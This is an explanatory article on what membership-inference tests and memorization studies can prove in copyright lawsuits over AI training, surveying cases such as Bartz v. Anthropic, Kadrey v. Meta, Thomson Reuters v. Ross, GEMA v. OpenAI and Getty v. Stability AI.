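# Membership inference as evidence in copyright cases: what showing that a work was used in training does and does not prove

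## Membership, memorization and copying

Membership inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating, from the way a machine-learning model behaves, whether its developer trained it on a particular item. Security researchers took up the methods to study privacy: they wanted to know, for instance, whether an outsider could tell that a hospital had used one patient's record. Copyright owners have since found another use for them. Many authors, newspapers and music publishers believe that AI companies trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on their work without a licence, and a membership test seems to offer a way of checking from the outside. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about training. (Mark Lemley is a Stanford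 law professor who has represented AI companies in some of these cases; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.)

Even a perfect membership test would show only that a text was in the training set, the collection of texts used to build the model. A court has to decide who made a copy, when they made it, how much protected expression they copied, and whether the law excuses the copying. How much the test helps with those questions depends on what happens between downloading a book and releasing a chatbot.

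### How training works

Developers first collect text, usually from scraped web pages, ready-made archives such as Common Crawl, licensed material and, in some cases, pirate libraries, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers then remove junk, duplicates, "next" buttons and sometimes the lines that name the author or owner, and merge what is left. The Pile, a public dataset used to train a number of language models, combines 22 sources, one of which, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing tracker. Developers often give favoured sources extra weight, so the same document can go through training more than once. Several copies of a work may already exist on several machines before training begins.

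Software next turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

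The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates how training changes a model's weights with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Training on a line by Lemony Snicket, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely. After training on an enormous number of passages, the weights reflect all of them together, most of them very faintly.

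Membership tests work because training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it was trained on. An unexpectedly high probability therefore hints that a text was in the training set. The hint is often weak, because a model also gives high probability to any text that is easy to predict.

To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a separate rule picks one, and the cycle repeats. The rule may always take the most probable token, which gives the same output every time, or it may draw at random, so one prompt can yield many different outputs. Companies usually train the model further to follow instructions, then put it in a product with filters and search tools. A chatbot's output is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model's weights contain.

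### Three facts that come apart

People tend to confuse three claims about a work and a model: that the work was in the training set (membership), that the model can reproduce it from its weights (memorization), and that someone made a kind of copy that copyright law reserves to the owner (copying).

A model can memorize one book in its training data almost completely and another much less. Researchers including Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has made public, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. Getting a model to output memorized text this way is called extraction. The researchers tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's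 training data, as the record of Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta shows. The model produced a plausible pastiche and no near-verbatim passage. It did supply the names "James Stark" and "Sandman Slim", which were not in the prompt, but it could have learned them from reviews and fan pages. Without the court record, this experiment could not have shown that the book was in the training data.

The failure with *Sandman Slim* does not prove that the model memorized none of it, since other prompts might succeed where these failed. It also has no bearing on whether Meta made copies, because a developer has to store a book and load it to train on it. A novel used once in training can leave no recoverable text in the model even though the developer reproduced it several times.

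A chatbot can also reproduce a work that was not in its training set. Suppose a user asks about an event that took place yesterday, and the answer contains three paragraphs copied from a newspaper article. The product may have run a web search and pasted the article into the model's prompt, which engineers call retrieval. If the model's training ended last year, the article cannot have been in the training set. Retrieval still involves copying, and the U.S. Copyright Office treats that copying as a reproduction in its own right. Anyone who offers verbatim output as proof of training has to rule out retrieval first.

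Some developers use one model to rewrite human-written works and then train another on the result; the U.S. Copyright Office cites Microsoft's Phi-4 model as an example of this practice. If a developer trains only on the rewritten version of a textbook, a test for the textbook's own wording may correctly come back negative, even though the developer copied the textbook in order to rewrite it. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) examines this scenario and finds that existing tests respond mainly to surface wording and the type of text, which are poor evidence that a model has absorbed a specific work.

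A model may have been trained on *Pride and Prejudice* and be able to recite it. This infringes no one's copyright, because the book was published in 1813 and its copyright has expired.

The three facts are related, however, because a model cannot memorize a passage that never appeared in its training data. When a few opening words produce 300 pages of *Harry Potter*, the match cannot be a coincidence, and some copy of that text was in the training set. A short, famous passage might have come from a quotation on a website. Extraction is therefore good evidence of membership, but knowing that a work was in the training data does little to show that it can be extracted.

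Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) go further in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, arguing that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They distinguish the copies a developer makes for training, any copy in the finished model, and any copy in its output. The examples above support keeping these separate. Whether weights that hold a memorized work are themselves a copy of it is much more contentious, and courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers in 2025.

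### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, the claimant must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of the western states, lists these two requirements. The claimant must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely than not.

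The copying element has two parts, which the Ninth Circuit in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020) called "copying" and "unlawful appropriation". The first, which lawyers often call actual copying, means that the defendant took from the claimant's work and did not arrive at the same thing independently. The second depends on substantial similarity, which asks whether the defendant took enough protected expression, not counting facts and ideas. A news report that mostly conveys facts is therefore protected only against near-verbatim copying, whereas a novelist can object to the taking of distinctive characters and plot.

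Claimants rarely have a witness to the copying, so courts allow circumstantial proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, a claimant can prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Without evidence of access, the claimant can instead show a similarity so striking that coincidence cannot explain it. The defendant may answer by proving independent creation.

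Membership evidence can help prove access and actual copying. It could be very strong evidence of both, stronger than the usual argument that a songwriter must have heard a song on the radio. But it cannot make up for a lack of similarity. The Ninth Circuit used to accept a weaker showing of similarity when the proof of access was strong, but it abandoned that rule in *Skidmore*. A claimant who complains about a chatbot's output must therefore show that the output resembles the work, even if the work was certainly in the training set. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the same view of claims that a model's weights infringe. Similarity is easier to show for the files that the developer downloaded, since they normally contain the entire work.

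A plaintiff who proves both elements can still lose, because US law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use. The defendant must prove fair use, and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. US courts have disagreed about whether fair use covers training, and a membership test provides little evidence on most of the four factors.

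Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to give authors an exclusive right over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction". In *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that parts of a work are also protected because they share the originality of the whole. In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work or any substantial part of it, and counts electronic storage as copying. Both systems have lists of specific exceptions rather than an open-ended defence like fair use.

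### Why claimants turn to tests, and how to read their scores

Developers rarely publish their training sets, and a claimant who has not yet sued usually has no way to inspect them. But anyone with an internet connection can often use the trained model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* calls membership inference a "natural candidate" for filling this gap, though it raises doubts about whether it can.

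Researchers report the quality of a membership test with three numbers. Suppose a researcher has ten articles and knows which five the developer used. The test gives each article a score, and a higher score suggests membership more strongly. The five members score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the five non-members score 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The researcher chooses a cutoff and flags every article that scores above it. The first number, the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of members that the test flags. The second, the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake.

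| Cutoff | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5.5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2.5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the cutoff identifies more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The third number, the AUC (area under the curve), summarizes the test without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The member scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

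For a copyright claim, the false-positive rate matters most, because a false positive means accusing a developer of using a work it never used. The AUC does not reveal that rate. In the table, an AUC of 0.8 appears with false-positive rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. The 0% in the top row is also unreliable, because five non-members are far too few to expose an error that occurs one time in fifty.

### Carlini's warning to lawyers

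Lawyers on both sides were citing research of this kind before anyone had settled what it could prove. Much of it came from Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who led several of the early papers on extracting training data from models. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) told the lawyers that the papers support one conclusion, that models sometimes output data they were trained on. That is enough to refute a company's claim that its model cannot reproduce training data, but it does not show that a model reproduces a particular claimant's book.

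The difficulty is that Carlini's teams were studying privacy, so they looked for things like phone numbers and faces and paid little attention to expressive writing. They prompted the models adversarially, to find the worst case. They also reported minimums, because once they had shown that leakage happens, they had little reason to keep counting. In the first paper, the team extracted about 600 training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after checking only 1,800 candidates by hand. Some people have wrongly cited this result as proof that models memorize only 600 items out of billions.

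One court filing relied on a later paper about image models and stressed that the researchers had found only 109 copies among 175 million generated images. Carlini objects that the team generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training examples, so the proper comparison is 109 out of 350,000, or about one in 3,200 instead of one in 1.6 million. Even the corrected figure doesn't show how often the model copies copyrighted art, because a team looking for such art would have searched differently and might have found much more. Getty Images, a photo agency suing over the same kind of model, cited the same paper for the opposite purpose, although the researchers had found no Getty pictures among the copies.

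Carlini thinks judges have handled this better than lawyers. When programmers suing over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, relied on a finding that larger models memorize more, the court was unpersuaded because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' works and was not exclusively about Copilot. In a case against the art site DeviantArt, the judge refused to let the defence use the figure of 109 to end the claim at the outset. Carlini advises litigants to collect evidence for the case at hand. The Copilot court's objection would also apply to a membership test whose published error rate was measured on a different model and other people's texts.

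## Copies made before and during training

In the US lawsuits that have gone furthest, nobody proved copying with a membership test. Claimants relied on the companies' own files, catalogues and emails, and in one case on a side-by-side comparison of documents. The judges then had to decide which copies the law excuses, which is complicated because a company that trains a model on a novel copies it many times for several reasons.

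In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the owner of the legal database Westlaw sued a start-up that had built a rival search tool. All three cases produced rulings at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a question without a trial if the facts that matter are not in dispute.

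### Acquiring the work

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that Anthropic got its books in two ways. Between early 2021 and July 2022, the company downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate libraries: Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). From 2024, it bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

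Every download or scan of a work is a reproduction. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on AI training that building a training set from copyrighted works clearly involves the reproduction right, because developers download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and save filtered versions.

Alsup held that Anthropic's scans were fair use but rejected that defense for its downloads. Each scan replaced a paper book that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies stayed the same and none left the company. He wrote that someone who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". He doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it, but he did not have to decide this because Anthropic had kept all the files.

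A membership test cannot distinguish a pirated copy from a purchased one. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* was in all three pirate libraries, while her novel *The Spare Room* appears only in the judge's list of scanned books. If a Claude model had trained on both, a perfect test would give the same result for each, although Bartz had a piracy claim only over *The Lost Night*.

### Keeping a library

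Anthropic stored the files in a central "research library" and planned to keep them "forever". Engineers selected sets of books from this library to train particular models. The company also kept books that it had decided never to train on, or never to train on again.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training. Alsup found a second purpose, building a general-purpose library for whatever uses might come up later. He drew on a 1990s case against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Texaco had paid for the journals in its central library, but the courts did not excuse the extra copies its scientists kept at their desks. Anthropic had not paid even for its first copies. Alsup held that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. He made no final ruling on copies that engineers had taken from the library for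 purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence about them.

A copyright owner has the same claim over a book in Anthropic's library whether or not any model trained on it, even if the file sat unused for years. Proof of training might help the company, since a developer that defends a download as a step towards training has to show that the two were connected.

Meta successfully connected its downloading of books to training in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), ruling two days after Alsup in the same federal district, held that a court must judge a download by its ultimate purpose. Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama. He considered training highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new and different purpose, so he found the downloading transformative as well.

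The authors replied that Meta had never used some of its downloads for training. Their only evidence came from an employee who did not know whether Meta had used every copy of LibGen. Two other employees said they knew of no downloads made for any purpose other than training. Better evidence of unused copies might have helped the authors a little, but Chhabria added that fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible.

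The two judges disagree on the law here, but they also had different facts. Alsup had evidence of internal messages about keeping all the books in the world, and Chhabria had no comparable evidence about Meta.

### Cleaning, tokenizing and training

Once Anthropic had chosen a book for training, it made a working copy of the file from the library. It then made a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers, and a tokenized copy. During training it copied the tokenized version repeatedly. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made.

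US law defines a copy as an object from which someone can recover the work, with a machine if necessary. A person cannot read a tokenized novel, but the developer's dictionary can turn its numbers back into text. The recovered text may not match the original exactly. Anthropic, for example, reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study", but most of an author's sentences would survive.

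Alsup treated all of these as training copies and held that they were fair use. He compared a model to a person who reads widely and then writes something new, and he accepted that Anthropic needed an enormous amount of text. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude ever gave users a copy of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had.

Membership evidence is most useful for proving these copies, since a reliable positive result proves that the developer made at least one of them. In *Bartz*, though, it would have proved only the copying that the judge ruled fair use.

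A work held briefly in a computer's memory during training may not count as a copy under the US Copyright Act, which requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company's buffer did not make copies when it stored each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds.

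The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report applies this rule to training. Developers usually first copy the whole training set to fast storage, which is an ordinary reproduction. They then load the works in batches for the model to process. The Office thought these short-lived copies might last long enough to infringe, depending on the model, hardware and software. A membership test cannot measure how long a batch stayed in memory, so a claimant would need engineering records.

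Claimants have had little reason to dispute the training batches, because the developer's stored files are easier to prove and last for years. The batches could matter more where someone trains directly on text streamed from a server in another country. In the EU, where temporary copies count as reproductions, much depends instead on exceptions such as the one for text and data mining.

### How the authors proved use in Bartz

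The authors could identify the pirated books from Anthropic's files, without inferring anything from Claude's behaviour. Most Books3 files had the book's title in the filename. For LibGen and PiLiMi, Anthropic had downloaded separate catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs. The authors' expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao, could count the copies of each book. There were five pirated copies of *The Herd*, another Bartz novel, and four of Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*.

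Linking those files to particular models was harder. The record showed that Anthropic had trained on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi, and Zhao identified two more from PiLiMi and at least three from the scanned books. Anthropic had also handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into the data for various models, but demanded it back in April 2025, and the parties were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled.

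The authors did not need a membership test at this point, because fair use is a defence and Anthropic had asked for summary judgment on it. Anthropic therefore had to supply the evidence, and Alsup resolved every gap in it against the company. He accepted that at least one book by each author had gone through every stage, from the library to the trained model.

### Identifying the books in the settlement

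In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to bring a class action on behalf of other copyright owners. Anthropic had objected that it would be extremely difficult to work out which books it had downloaded and who owned each one. Alsup answered in the *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Anthropic had needed to identify the books for its own purposes. Its engineers wanted to remove duplicates, because a model trained on several copies of a text tends to memorize it and perform worse. They also wanted to stop Claude from reciting copyrighted books. When the company stopped training on pirated copies, its models got worse, so it also needed a list of books to buy as replacements.

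The simplest way to identify a book was by its ISBN or Amazon's similar product number. A second way was to use a hash function, which turns a file or passage into a short string of letters and digits. Identical inputs always give the same string, so two people can check whether they hold the same text by comparing strings. Because a change of format also changes the string, the software first has to extract the plain text, standardize it and split it into passages. Zhao proposed to hash many passages of a claimant's book and look for matches in Anthropic's LibGen files.

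Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) called the judge's solutions "fanciful". The group, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, pointed out that someone would have to supply an electronic copy of each claimant's book to hash. That is a fair objection for out-of-print titles. A match would still be far stronger evidence than a membership score because it directly compares the claimant's text with the defendant's file, though a claimant can only make that comparison after getting access to the files.

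Alsup limited the class to books from LibGen and PiLiMi. MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) reported that he left out Books3 because its files came with less information and were less often complete, which would have made titles and authors too hard to identify. The class covered a downloaded book whether or not Anthropic had trained on it.

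The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial on the pirated library. Under the settlement, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book before costs and fees, and destroys the files it got from LibGen and PiLiMi, except any it is legally required to keep. Both sides had reasons to avoid a jury, because the authors could have won anything from $200 to $150,000 for each work, or nothing, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025).

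The seven million downloads shrank to a list of 482,460 works. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that the parties removed duplicates and foreign editions. A book also needed an ISBN or an Amazon number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Many authors got nothing because their books failed one of these conditions, although Anthropic may well have copied those books.

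Some authors were surprised not to be on the list because they had found their titles in a searchable LibGen dataset published by *The Atlantic*. The magazine compiled its data in March 2025, while Anthropic made its downloads in 2021 and 2022. Finding a book in a pirate library shows that a company could have taken it from there, but a claimant needs the version the company downloaded to show that it did.

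For the settlement only, Anthropic agreed that every listed book met the conditions, including that it had been downloaded. Claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. By April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 works, 91.3% of the list, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training but kept any claims about Claude's output.

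### Why Meta won, and why another company might not

Meta used Books3 for its early Llama models. It then discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for more books, but found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license them for AI training. In October 2022 it downloaded LibGen to see whether the books would be useful. The following spring, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries.

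Meta's datasets contained all of the plaintiffs' books, with at least 666 copies among them, and Meta did not dispute that it had reproduced them. The plaintiffs therefore already had all the evidence that a perfect membership test could have given them. They still lost, because Meta persuaded Judge Chhabria that the use was fair and the plaintiffs produced no useful evidence of harm to the market for their books.

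The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Llama could reproduce passages from the books. Meta's expert prompted the models to draw out training data and never got more than 50 tokens from any plaintiff's book. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the version of Llama most prone to reproducing text, and conceded that it would not generate any significant percentage of the books. Judge Chhabria thought this was far too little to replace a sale. In the Google Books case, an appeals court had accepted a search tool that let users see as much as 16% of a book.

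That finding applies only to the thirteen authors and the tests run in their case. A claimant whose book Llama had memorized as thoroughly as the first *Harry Potter* book could have presented very different evidence.

The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence. If the missing fee counted as harm, the defence would fail every time.

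Chhabria was much more sympathetic to an argument the authors barely made, that a model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of competing novels, none of which copies a protected passage. Lawyers call this market dilution. He wrote that readers would still look for books by Agatha Christie, but that the competing books could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected the damage to be worse for news, gardening guides, and ordinary romance and spy novels. He criticized Alsup, who had compared such competition to schools teaching children to write well and said that authors could complain of neither. Chhabria answered that no pupil can produce countless competing books with a tiny fraction of the usual effort.

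The judge thought that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. But the authors had offered no real evidence of market dilution beyond an expert's short discussion of reports that AI-generated books were flooding Amazon. In a closing passage quoted in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025), he suggested that they might even have won without a trial if they had presented better evidence. His ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs.

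To prove dilution, a claimant would have to compare the actual market with one in which companies had trained their models without copyrighted books. That comparison requires sales figures and evidence of how much worse the models would write. Testing whether Llama trained on a particular novel contributes almost nothing to the comparison, because removing one novel from the training set would hardly change the model.

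One claim against Meta survived the ruling. The company had used BitTorrent, file-sharing software that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. The authors say Meta must have distributed some of what it took. Meta answers that this does not show it uploaded any of their books. Any evidence of uploading would be in network logs and software settings, and testing Llama could not help either side.

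### Headnotes, questions and opinions in Ross

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the claimant had to prove copying, and the court found it by comparing texts. Westlaw publishes judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and adds headnotes, which are its editors' short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos to train a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions.

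Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labelled "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its software on them.

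Copying from the headnotes was hard to prove because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, and the court's opinion is free to use. In an invented example, a judge writes, "The tenant knew of the leak in March and told nobody until the ceiling fell in June." Westlaw's headnote reads, "A tenant who knows of a defect must report it within a reasonable time." If the memo asks whether a tenant who knows of a defect must report it within a reasonable time, the writer almost certainly had the headnote open. But if the judge had used the words in the headnote, the writer could have taken the question straight from the opinion.

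The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, therefore compared the headnote, the memo question and the opinion. He concentrated on 2,830 headnotes for which Ross's own expert had said the questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. He concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. He left the other headnotes for trial (Ballard Spahr, 2025). He also felt able to judge substantial similarity without an expert because he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is* quotes him as calling the resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying".

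The opinion served as a control because it showed what a memo question would probably look like if the writer had never seen the headnote. Bibas could therefore set aside any similarity that came from the shared public source. A membership test needs a similar control for texts that are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

Nobody had to test Ross's software, and testing it might not have helped. The software returned only passages from existing opinions and was not a generative model, so no headnote could appear in its answers. A test for a headnote's exact wording would also have been difficult because the training material contained questions based on the headnotes.

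In the same ruling, on 11 February 2025, Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. ABA Journal reported that he had changed his mind about the case. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit before any trial on the remaining headnotes. On appeal, it no longer contested that LegalEase had copied the headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions. The questions left were whether headnotes are original enough for copyright protection and whether the use was fair.

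On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on both questions. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had set out to compete with it directly. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search feature on the headnotes. These facts were much worse for Ross than those in *Kadrey* were for Meta, whose chatbot nobody uses as a replacement for reading a particular novel. In *Bartz*, Alsup had already treated Bibas's ruling as a poor guide to generative AI, and the Third Circuit's decision does not settle how the defence applies to chatbots.

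### When the company admits the copying

By the time of the decisive rulings, Meta and Ross no longer disputed that they had copied the works. The judges focused on why the companies had copied them and how the copying affected the owners' market, and membership evidence does little to answer either question. Thirteen authors could show that Meta had their books and trained on them, but they received nothing for the training. The owners of nearly half a million books will share $1.5 billion from Anthropic without having to show that it trained on any of them.

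A membership test is more useful when a company denies using a work or will not disclose what it used. Even then, a claimant who succeeds with the test has shown only that the work was used in training, which was undisputed in *Kadrey*.

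## Whether the model or its output is a copy

A developer's stored files are usually the easiest copies to prove, but a claim over them may fail. The developer may have made them in another country, or a court may excuse them, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria excused the training copies in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The claimant can then argue that the finished model or the chatbot's answers contain a copy of the work. The argument about the model is more ambitious. If the weights hold a copy of a novel, the developer makes another copy each time it installs the model on a server, and a US court can order infringing copies destroyed.

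### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in its favour. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics (Klos, 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). The judges had to decide whether the training had left copies inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

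ChatGPT had answered simple questions about the songs with large parts of the lyrics. The judges compared those answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. A rough calculation supports them. A model that had never seen a song but could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous for a lyric, would get thirty words in a row right about once in a billion attempts. The court did not do this calculation or need it, since OpenAI had conceded the training. If OpenAI had denied it, the match would not have shown whether the model learned the words from a licensed lyrics site or from a fan's blog.

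It is harder to say how a model's weights can be a copy, since nobody can point to the numbers in GPT-4o that hold a chorus. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a copy still counts if people need a machine to read it, so the judges thought it irrelevant that the models held the words only as probabilities.

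OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, which draws on the court's press release, reports that the court disagreed because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models that memorized it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information and to pay damages. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. ChatGPT had evidently got some words wrong, but the judges found the original elements recognizable every time.

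*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, criticizes the court for treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a text as a stored copy. Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most scholars in Germany and abroad share the court's view. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, hold that memorization falls outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify a specific work within the weights. That objection seems too strong, because nobody can find a song by looking at the bytes of a compressed music file either, and the file is certainly a copy. The better objection is that a music player produces the same song every time, while a chatbot may produce the lyric on one attempt and something else on the next.

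OpenAI's appeal was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026.

### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. According to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette, Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Even a perfect membership test would not have helped Getty, because it could not have shown where Stability copied the photographs.

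Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement, which UK law allows against a company that imports or deals in an "infringing copy" it did not make in the UK. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because Stability had to copy photographs to train the model. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the weights stored any photographs.

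Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion had never stored or reproduced Getty's works and so was not a copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this question, which she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

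The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had transcripts in which ChatGPT reproduced the song lyrics. In London, Getty did not contend that the model contained its pictures, and Judge Smith had to decide only whether a model can infringe because of how it was made. A claimant who could get Stable Diffusion to output a particular photograph would have a different case from Getty's.

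### Copies that appear some of the time

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains copies of works it can reproduce. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work in its outputs. They think the statute and case law give judges little help, because earlier technologies either stored a work or did not. A language model holds statistical relationships that may produce the work, with a probability between almost zero and almost one.

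Lemley and Cooper's prediction fits both European rulings. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to ordinary questions, and Getty did not try to show that anyone could retrieve its photographs from Stable Diffusion. Lemley and Cooper call the rule they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they consider it the most likely reading of current law.

Under this rule, a model trained on two novels in the same run may count as a copy of one and not the other. Proof that both were in the training set would not establish which novel the model counts as a copy of.

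How often this would happen depends on how unevenly models memorize books, which Cooper, Gokaslan, Lemley and colleagues measured in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (May 2025). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the researchers could compute the exact probability that it gives to each token.

They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to each correct token in turn, so they did not need to generate text millions of times and wait for a match.

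The chance of an exact 50-token match is the product of fifty probabilities, so it is low unless nearly all of them are close to 1. The table gives this chance for a model that assigns the same probability to every correct token.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of reproducing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 61% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 90% | about 1 in 200 |
| 80% | about 1 in 70,000 |

To have an even chance of reproducing a passage word for word, the model has to assign each token a probability of about 98.6% on average. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, meaning that each of the passages covering that much of the book had a better than even chance of being reproduced. It had memorized 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The share also varied by model. Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of about the same size, had memorized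 only 4.4% of the same *Harry Potter* book.

The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorized most of the books they tested, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984*. Popular novels turn up all over the web in quotations, reviews and pirated copies, which probably explains some of the difference, though Meta could also have trained on some books more often than others.

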